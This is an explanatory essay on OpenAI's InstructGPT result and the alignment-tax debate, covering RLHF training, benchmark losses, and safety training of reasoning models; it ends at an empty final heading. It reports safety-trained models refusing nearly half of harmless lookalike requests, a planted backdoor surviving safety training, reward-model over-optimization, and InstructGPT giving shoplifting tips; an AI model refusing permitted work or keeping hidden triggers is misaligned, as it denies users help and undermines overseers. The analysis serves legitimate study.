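# The InstructGPT result: a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3

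## What the experiment compared and what it found

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI made them by further training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using answers and rankings from people it had hired. The models came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are generally more capable and cost more to run. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports the project's best-known finding, that hired judges, called labelers, preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

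OpenAI presented this as a result about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Others have since cited it as evidence that aligning a system reduces its usefulness only slightly, or even increases it. How strongly it supports that claim depends on what the labelers were comparing, much of which the headline omits.

### Why GPT-3 often ignored instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model trained this way continues documents. If the document so far is a request, a likely continuation is another request, because lists of similar requests are common on the web.

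OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), shows how both models responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT gave a simple account for a child, in which people went to the Moon and sent back pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

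In a less tidy example from the paper's appendix, a labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The 175B GPT-3 added the missing last step of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. The 175B InstructGPT began with the same baking step, which the labeler hadn't requested, and then listed the ingredients.

In many such cases GPT-3 could do the task but did not attempt it. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code about half the time. Users had learned to work around this with a "few-shot" prompt, which puts a few solved examples before the real request so that the most likely continuation is another solution. OpenAI suggested thinking of the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. On that view, the labelers were largely comparing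 a small model that tries to do the task with a large one that often doesn't.

### The three training steps

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model trains to score well with the second. Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Stiennon and colleagues applied it in 2020 to language models that summarize text. The InstructGPT team followed their recipe closely, extending it from summaries to the requests OpenAI's customers were making.

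Those requests came through the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing, and smaller shares were for answers to questions, brainstorming or chat. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, labeled the data.

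In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Labelers wrote about 11,300 of these, since customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by varying the examples that went with it.

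**Step 2: the reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, a labeler ranked between four and nine model outputs. Four outputs give 6 pairs to learn from and nine give 36. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2}{K_i(K_i-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs }(a,b)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,a) - r_\theta(x_i,b)\big)$$

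$N$ is the number of prompts, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt. The labeler ranked $K_i$ answers to $x_i$, which gives $K_i(K_i-1)/2$ pairs. In each pair, the labeler preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The sums and the fractions in front of them average first over the pairs for each prompt and then over all the prompts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

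If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the reward model is in effect predicting a 73% chance that a labeler picks it, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the pair adds about 0.31 to the average. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the pair adds 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the pair adds 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the labelers' own written answers score 0 on average.

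**Step 3: reinforcement learning.** The model receives a customer's prompt, writes one answer and gets one score from the reward model. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then shifts the model, in small steps, towards answers that score higher. This step used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no further human labels. The version that OpenAI calls InstructGPT, PPO-ptx, maximizes the following:

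$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, with parameters $\phi$. Given prompt $x$, it assigns answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)$, and the supervised model assigns the same answer the probability $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$. $E$ means an average over the set written beneath it. The first set contains prompts paired with answers written by the model being trained.

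The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what labelers like, and training a model to maximize its score without limit tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02. If an answer is about 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the supervised one, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 10 and the penalty is 0.2 points of reward. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best ratings to those trained with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02.

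The last term rewards the model for still predicting $x$ well, where $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$. The term's weight, $\gamma$, is 27.8, or 0 in plain PPO. Ouyang and colleagues added the term because plain PPO had made the model worse at some academic benchmarks. It had little effect on labelers' preferences.

All three InstructGPT models were trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because a 175B reward model required a lot of compute and its training could be unstable. The 1.3B model therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. The reward model isn't needed after training, so the comparison with GPT-3 is fair for the models people would run, but it slightly understates what it took to make the smaller one.

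### The evidence behind the 1.3B claim

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers compared each model's output with that of the 175B SFT model, which the researchers chose as a fixed baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won. The claim that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 is based on the smaller model's higher win rate against this baseline.

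The paper's text gives no percentage for the direct comparison between the 1.3B InstructGPT and the 175B GPT-3. The 85% figure often quoted with the claim is for the 175B InstructGPT against the 175B GPT-3. The table lists the main preference figures in the text. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions.

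| Comparison | How often labelers preferred the first model |
| --- | --- |
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| 175B InstructGPT against GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| 175B InstructGPT against GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT (apparently the 175B) against the 175B SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN against the 175B SFT model | 29.8 ± 2% |
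| GPT-3 trained on T0 against the 175B SFT model | 26.8 ± 2% |

The small model's result is indirect, but FLAN and T0 allow a rough check because they have both direct and indirect figures. The reward model's rule converts differences in score into odds of winning. Applied to the win rates against the SFT model, it predicts that InstructGPT should beat the T0 model 88% of the time and the FLAN model 87% of the time. In the direct comparisons, InstructGPT won 79% and 78% of the time. In these two cases, the indirect method ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. The 1.3B claim is only about order, so it is probably safe, but how strongly labelers preferred the small model is less certain.

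The gap between the 1.3B model and GPT-3 looks large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the InstructGPT paper's main chart to estimate that the gain from RLHF over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matched a more than 130-fold increase in model size. Since 175 billion is about 135 times 1.3 billion, this means that the 1.3B model after RLHF outscored the 175B SFT model, with a win rate above 50%. Plain GPT-3 did worst of all the models, and it scored below the FLAN and T0 versions on labelers' 1-to-7 quality ratings, which suggests a win rate under 30%. The gap would then be at least 20 points, far outside the error bars.

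### How much of the gain came before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced only part of the improvement, though the method's name can suggest otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues report that plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt did clearly better, the SFT models did better again, and the PPO models, which added reinforcement learning, did best.

The 175B models can be roughly compared by their win rates against the SFT model, which is itself at 50% by construction. Plain GPT-3 is probably somewhere below 30%, and InstructGPT is at about 73%. GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt had quality ratings similar to those of the FLAN and T0 models, so its win rate may not be far from theirs. On these figures, roughly half of the improvement from plain GPT-3 to InstructGPT came before any reinforcement learning, from a better prompt and then from imitating some 13,000 written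 answers. The choice of answers seems to have mattered more than the number, since training on a million examples from FLAN or T0 left GPT-3 well short of the SFT model on customers' prompts.

Davidson and colleagues express the same comparisons in terms of model size. By their reading, a good prompt was worth more than a 130-fold increase in size, supervised fine-tuning more than a further 30-fold, and RLHF more than 130-fold on top of that. Taken at face value, the first figure means that labelers preferred a 1.3B GPT-3 with a good prompt and no extra training to the plain 175B GPT-3, so the plain model was fairly easy to beat. The stronger result is that the small InstructGPT also beat the 175B GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt and, on the same reading of the chart, the 175B SFT model.

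Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning optimizes for labelers' preference. This is a good reason not to conclude that RLHF gave a 1.3B model the general abilities of a 175B one, even though labelers did prefer the small model. On most academic benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

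### Was the comparison fair to GPT-3?

The test prompts came from people who were using an early version of InstructGPT, so they tended to be plain instructions. Someone writing for GPT-3 would have set up a pattern for it to continue, such as a heading about baby names followed by a numbered list with the first two filled in. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. I think this check matters most because its prompts were written for GPT-3.

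GPT-3 might also have done badly because it lacked a good prompt. To find one, two of the researchers held a competition. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes, and the winner was the prefix whose outputs got the highest scores from the reward model. With that prefix, raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. More effort, or a prompt written for each task, might have narrowed the gap further, but the study didn't test this.

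The labelers who judged the test had also supplied the training data, so the models may have learned the tastes of a few dozen particular people. To check this, the researchers hired a second group from the same two companies, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small difference suggests that the reward models learned preferences the labelers had in common. All the labelers were paid contractors, so these tests don't show whether other people share their preferences.

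The labelers had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. There is only informal evidence of what the customers themselves preferred. Leike told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that customers who had tried the models in beta also much preferred InstructGPT's responses (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). However, the models in OpenAI's commercial service were updated versions with a slightly different training method, so customers' reactions to them don't quite test the models in the paper.

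Labelers often disagreed with one another. Two training labelers picked the same output about 73% of the time, and two of the newly hired ones about 77%, where chance alone would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rate, 73%, among researchers judging summaries, so this is probably about as much agreement as such tasks allow. The reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would have. To save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of prompts, and it cannot explain margins as wide as those reported. But with one opinion per comparison, it is impossible to tell which prompts would have consistently divided people.

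## Whether the result shows that alignment costs little or nothing

An alignment tax is any extra expense, effort or loss of performance that comes from making an AI system aligned. Ouyang and colleagues cared about it because people have a reason to use an unaligned model if the aligned one does worse at tasks they want done, and companies may ignore an alignment method whose tax is too high. They called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique".

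Leike, who co-led the project, later divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned model it came from. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that go into aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

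The argument that the method has a low alignment tax rests on three premises: RLHF took little compute compared with training GPT-3, the researchers reversed most of the losses on benchmarks, and people preferred the resulting model. If all three hold, a company gives up almost nothing by aligning its model, and it gains customers.

### What the training cost

A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in one day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the 175B models, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and experimental runs also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give no figure. Mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time, so perhaps half of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to preserving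 skills that GPT-3 already had.

Developing InstructGPT cost more in labor than in compute. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, including the code, labelers and researchers. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, but that in practice developers would probably spend more on aligning larger models because their higher development costs justify more effort. Alignment added a delay of about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. He didn't expect that to last, because more capable models would eventually need different techniques.

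*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) provides some evidence on how the compute needed for alignment grows with model size. It measured the training compute required to bring open models of different sizes to a fixed safety target. For resistance to adversarial attacks on small text classifiers, compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions and about zero for correcting false answers. All three exponents are below 1, so compute grew more slowly than model size, although for the Qwen models the growth steepened towards the largest sizes.

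The results for two other failures were less encouraging. Canale could not determine whether the effort needed to correct sycophancy grows more slowly than model size. A planted backdoor (hidden bad behavior triggered by a particular phrase) was quick to remove when the trainer knew the phrase, but otherwise survived safety training at four of five model sizes. The effort needed to fix a failure is hard to estimate when nobody has found it. Canale is a single independent author and makes no claim about frontier models.

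### How much performance came back

Plain PPO, the version of reinforcement learning that didn't mix in pretraining text, made GPT-3 much worse at some tasks. The table shows the 175B models' scores on three benchmarks, where higher is better. SQuADv2 has questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable, and DROP has questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

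| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2, about three quarters of the loss on translation and only 15% of the loss on zero-shot DROP. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, InstructGPT scored 80.7% zero-shot, against 78.1% for GPT-3. "Most of the losses were reversed" is therefore a fair summary, but it leaves out the zero-shot DROP score, which nearly halved.

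The DROP result may be less bad than it looks. The supervised model already scored only 15.79 zero-shot, so most of the decline came from training the model to imitate labelers' answers, before any reinforcement learning. With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT was within two points of GPT-3. DROP's scoring measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even when it is right. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the difference between the results with and without examples.

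The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the 1.3B model, they raised the penalty to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on the DROP and SQuADv2 benchmarks never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Giving enough weight to pretraining text restored both scores with little loss of reward.

The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The penalty compares the two models' answers to customers' prompts, and training is supposed to change those answers. A strong penalty therefore blocks the improvement and does little to protect skills those prompts rarely use, such as translating French. The pretraining term applies to other text, so the model can change how it answers customers while still training on other skills.

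The protection did not fully hold when the researchers trained the 1.3B model for twice as long. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The alignment tax they reported therefore depends partly on when they stopped training.

### The preferred model was still a small model

The third premise, that people preferred the result, is true, but preference is a poor guide to these skills. The 1.3B InstructGPT whose outputs labelers preferred was far behind the 175B GPT-3 on benchmarks:

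| Benchmark | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.781 |
| DROP, few-shot | 25.43 | 23.89 | 35.27 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 58.86 | 58.33 | 69.75 |
| French to English, few-shot | 31.37 | 27.67 | 39.93 |

Training on human feedback left the small model's scores on these tests roughly unchanged or slightly lower. Labelers still preferred the model because they were judging its responses to the kinds of requests customers made. Only about 18% of those requests involved classification or question answering, which public benchmarks mostly measure.

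Leike used the 1.3B comparison to argue that standard benchmarks miss a model's "usability", and that the alignment tax on usability was strongly negative. He wrote that base models are hard to use "because they aren't trying to help you". This seems right for a customer who wants a product description, since the small model gives the better answer and, if running costs scale with parameters, costs less than a hundredth as much to run. A customer who needs figures worked out from a long passage would do better with the large model and a good prompt. Whether the tax is positive or negative can depend on the task, so no single number from this experiment is enough to determine it.

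Leike also proposed a way to turn performance losses into money. Suppose an aligned model can match the unaligned one if it writes several answers and keeps the best. The tax is then the extra computing power this takes. Writing two answers every time ("best-of-2") doubles the work, which is a 100% tax. If a share $p$ of tasks needs $n$ answers and the rest need one, the tax is

$$T = p\,(n-1)$$

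Leike's example uses best-of-4 sampling on 10% of tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. By his definition the tax should be 30%, because the first of the four answers isn't extra, so average compute is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ times the original. The measure also assumes that someone can tell which answer is best, and that the model sometimes gets the task right, since no number of attempts will make up the loss if it never does.

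He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily. A tax would matter much less for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post, argues that the best outcome is an alignment technique that improves capabilities so much that every developer has to adopt it, including those who don't care about safety. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and the leading labs all adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, which measured their opinions rather than the tax itself.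 About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

The post relies on Anthropic's early work for measurements. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had found that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then compared RLHF across model sizes. Small models had a "severe" alignment tax, performing worse on a wide range of evaluations after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters performed better after RLHF when the prompt had no examples, and as well as before when it had some. The crossover was at around 10 billion parameters. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code.

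OpenAI's data don't follow the simple pattern this result might suggest, in which the tax disappears as models grow. Under plain PPO, the 175B model lost more than the 1.3B and 6B models on few-shot SQuADv2, DROP and translation. On SQuADv2, it lost 17.8 points, while the other two lost 10 to 11. Mixing in pretraining text eliminated the 175B model's loss on SQuADv2, so the training method seems to have mattered at least as much as size. Anthropic's bonus also appeared only when prompts had no examples, which suggests that RLHF was mostly making existing skills easier to use, as it did for GPT-3.

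One of several objections in the comments on the LessWrong post was that the gain comes from the helpfulness part of the training. The commenter argued that raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that a model rewarded only for helpfulness would probably be at least as capable. In the commenter's view, the harmlessness part still has a downside, which users notice when a model refuses their requests. The post's reply was that RLHF changes much more than refusals and accounts for much of the difference in behavior between GPT-4 and its base model.

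The reply is true but doesn't address the objection, which is about which part of the training produced the benefit. The InstructGPT result can't show which part did either, because labelers put helpfulness first during training, even for harmful requests. Leike himself noted that the 1.3B comparison left out content restrictions, which might add an alignment tax. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He cautioned that the products also differed in other ways.

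Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "alignment tax". The first is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, which could well be negative. The second is how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. RLHF's commercial success is evidence only about the first, because RLHF could make every chatbot more useful without making safe transformative AI any easier to build relative to dangerous AI. The post's reply accepted the distinction and expressed hope for techniques that are both useful and powerful enough to make safe systems the easier ones to build.

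A third objection was that money spent on alignment is still a tax if the lab could have gained the same capability for less some other way. This objection looks weak for InstructGPT in 2022, since labelers preferred a model trained with human feedback to one a hundred times larger without it, and the feedback training used under 2% of the training compute. The objection would have more force against methods with smaller benefits.

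### Safety training and reasoning models

Since 2025, most research on the alignment tax has dealt with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. The usual term in this research is "safety tax", and the training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which is the part of alignment that InstructGPT largely left out.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses from one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal have a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long chains of reasoning. In the table, accuracy is the average over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the last column is the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

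| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but it lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science benchmark by 8 points and did not improve safety.

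Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training is a separate last step. However, they updated all of the model's parameters, made five passes over a narrow dataset and mixed in no reasoning problems. This is close to training GPT-3 with plain PPO, which had a similar effect. The experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can badly damage a model's abilities, but weaker evidence about the effects of careful training.

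Later work has found ways to reduce the loss of capability from alignment training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts training to a small, simple change in the parameters, made models about as safe as full fine-tuning and preserved most of their reasoning ability. Some models still became slightly worse at coding or mathematics.

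Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, looked at why the loss happens. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on its first few words, but ordinary fine-tuning trains it to copy every word of a fixed example, which disturbs its reasoning for no benefit. They instead had the model write its own responses and trained it, word by word, to match a copy of itself that had been given safety instructions. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning on five models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the largest gains on the smallest. But training a model on its own responses can't be enough to prevent the loss, since plain PPO also trained GPT-3 on its own answers and the loss still occurred.

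The most recent of these methods comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They train on safety and reasoning problems together, and remove the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning. If $g_s$ is the direction in which the safety examples push the parameters, and $g_r$ is the direction for the reasoning examples, the method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

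The safety direction $g_s$ and the reasoning direction $g_r$ conflict when their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative. The conflicting part is then removed from the safety update, which otherwise stays the same. For example, if $g_s = (1,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, the safety update becomes $(1,0)$. This protects reasoning only approximately, and only to the extent that the reasoning examples represent the skills people care about.

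It worked well on average. A 7B model's safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. A 14B model's average rose slightly, from 73.35 to 73.84. The averages hide some losses, such as a 6-point drop for the 7B model on one of the two coding benchmarks. Without the reasoning problems, the 7B model scored another 2 to 4 points lower in mathematics and coding, so it still helps to practice old skills during the new training, as the InstructGPT team did in 2022.

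But safety training also made the model refuse more of the harmless requests that Sun and colleagues wrote to superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 4.67% of them. After safety training it refused 47.67%, and adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22.33%. The matching safety scores suggest that the 7B reasoning results above come from the version that refused nearly half. These requests are deliberately tricky, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, refusing a legitimate request is a performance tax by Leike's definition, and reasoning benchmarks don't measure it.

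Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and finds that the remedies still leave a slight loss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. The second position fits the newer results better. With care, developers can now make open reasoning models much safer while losing around a point of average reasoning performance, and sometimes nothing. The evidence for no loss is much weaker once false refusals are counted. These studies of refusal training also haven't shown a benefit as large as InstructGPT's, because their models could already follow instructions and had no similar gain in usability left to make.

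## Whether labeler preference shows alignment or only helpfulness

A low alignment tax is worth little if the training doesn't actually align the model. Whether it aligned InstructGPT depends on what "aligned" means, and people use the word in at least three ways:

- The model does what its user intends. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as their aim, and they counted unstated wishes, such as wanting a true answer, as part of the intention.
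- The model is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers took this working definition from Askell and colleagues because they needed something more practical to evaluate.
- The model has aims that stay safe even when people can't check its work. This matters most to people who worry about AI systems far more capable than their overseers.

A model can be aligned in one sense and not in another. One prompt in the InstructGPT paper's appendix asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave tips, such as switching bar codes or bribing an employee. InstructGPT followed the user's intention better, and GPT-3's output was less harmful only because it didn't answer the question.

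People who read the 1.3B result optimistically conclude from labelers' preference for InstructGPT that the model is aligned. They then infer that because RLHF aligned InstructGPT, RLHF will also align more capable systems.

### What the labelers rewarded

Labelers put helpfulness first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models. The researchers made an exception for cases where the stakes were low and one output was much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases, labelers were told to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

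The win rates therefore reflect more than helpfulness. But the test prompts probably didn't often make labelers choose between helpfulness and other qualities, since only 3.9% asked for advice and 0.8% for a moral judgment. Labelers also marked whether each output contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. These problems were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between the models, so avoiding serious harm can explain little of the labelers' preference. They did, however, find InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate for a customer assistant.

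Honesty was harder to assess because it requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and the researchers had no way to find out what the model believed. They instead measured truthfulness, which is whether the model's statements about the world are correct.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Separate tests on public datasets are better evidence about honesty and harmlessness than the win rates. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that a model may answer by repeating a common myth. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In RealToxicityPrompts, the model completes a sentence, and a classifier scores the result from 0 to 1 for toxicity. CrowS-Pairs measures bias with pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. A model scores 1 if it gives both sentences equal probability and 0 if it gives all the probability to one of them. All the scores in the table are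 automatic.

| Measure | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 175B InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and informative answers | 19.3% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 68.9% |
| True answers, if told to decline unless certain | 34.0% | 35.5% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.233 | 0.196 |
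| Toxicity, asked to be offensive | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| Bias score, no instruction (higher is less biased) | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| Bias score, asked to be respectful | 0.419 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.243 |

The 1.3B InstructGPT gave true and informative answers only slightly more often than the 175B GPT-3. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the 175B GPT-3 was truthful much more often.

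Even these figures are probably too favorable to InstructGPT. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. When people rated the answers, the improvements in truthfulness were small but significant at the larger sizes. The 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labelers clearly preferred it.

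Part of the reason may be the pretraining text that the researchers mixed in to protect benchmark scores. By the automatic measure, the 1.3B model gave true and informative answers 52.4% of the time without it and 28.5% with it. At 175B the drop was much smaller, from 75.2% to 68.9%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing may bring back undesirable behaviors from the pretraining text, and repeating common myths could be one of them.

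On customers' prompts for closed-domain tasks such as summarizing, where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures pool all three model sizes, so they can't show how the 1.3B model did by itself.

The 175B InstructGPT model was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, more toxic when it asked for offensive language, and about the same when it asked for neither. One would expect this of a model that has become better at following instructions, good or bad. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps their models' greatest limitation. In human ratings on the same dataset, the SFT model was the least toxic and also the least preferred, possibly because it wrote very short or degenerate text.

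InstructGPT showed no improvement on bias. Asking it to be respectful lowered its score, which on this measure indicates more bias. But the measure counts any strong preference between two paired sentences as bias, even a preference for the less stereotyped one, so the drop may only mean that the model had become more certain of its choices.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model can follow an instruction well and still mislead. The prompt asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote about tasting "the essence of enlightenment" and smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It also wrote that no hard evidence supports these theories and that people should decide for themselves.

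The researchers' instructions warned labelers against this, saying that if a question assumes something false, the answer should refute the assumption and not call the matter unclear. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such questions, and that the model hedges too much because they had told labelers to reward humility about what is known. They picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. But InstructGPT's answer is more misleading than GPT-3's, which few readers would take seriously.

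### Whose preferences they were

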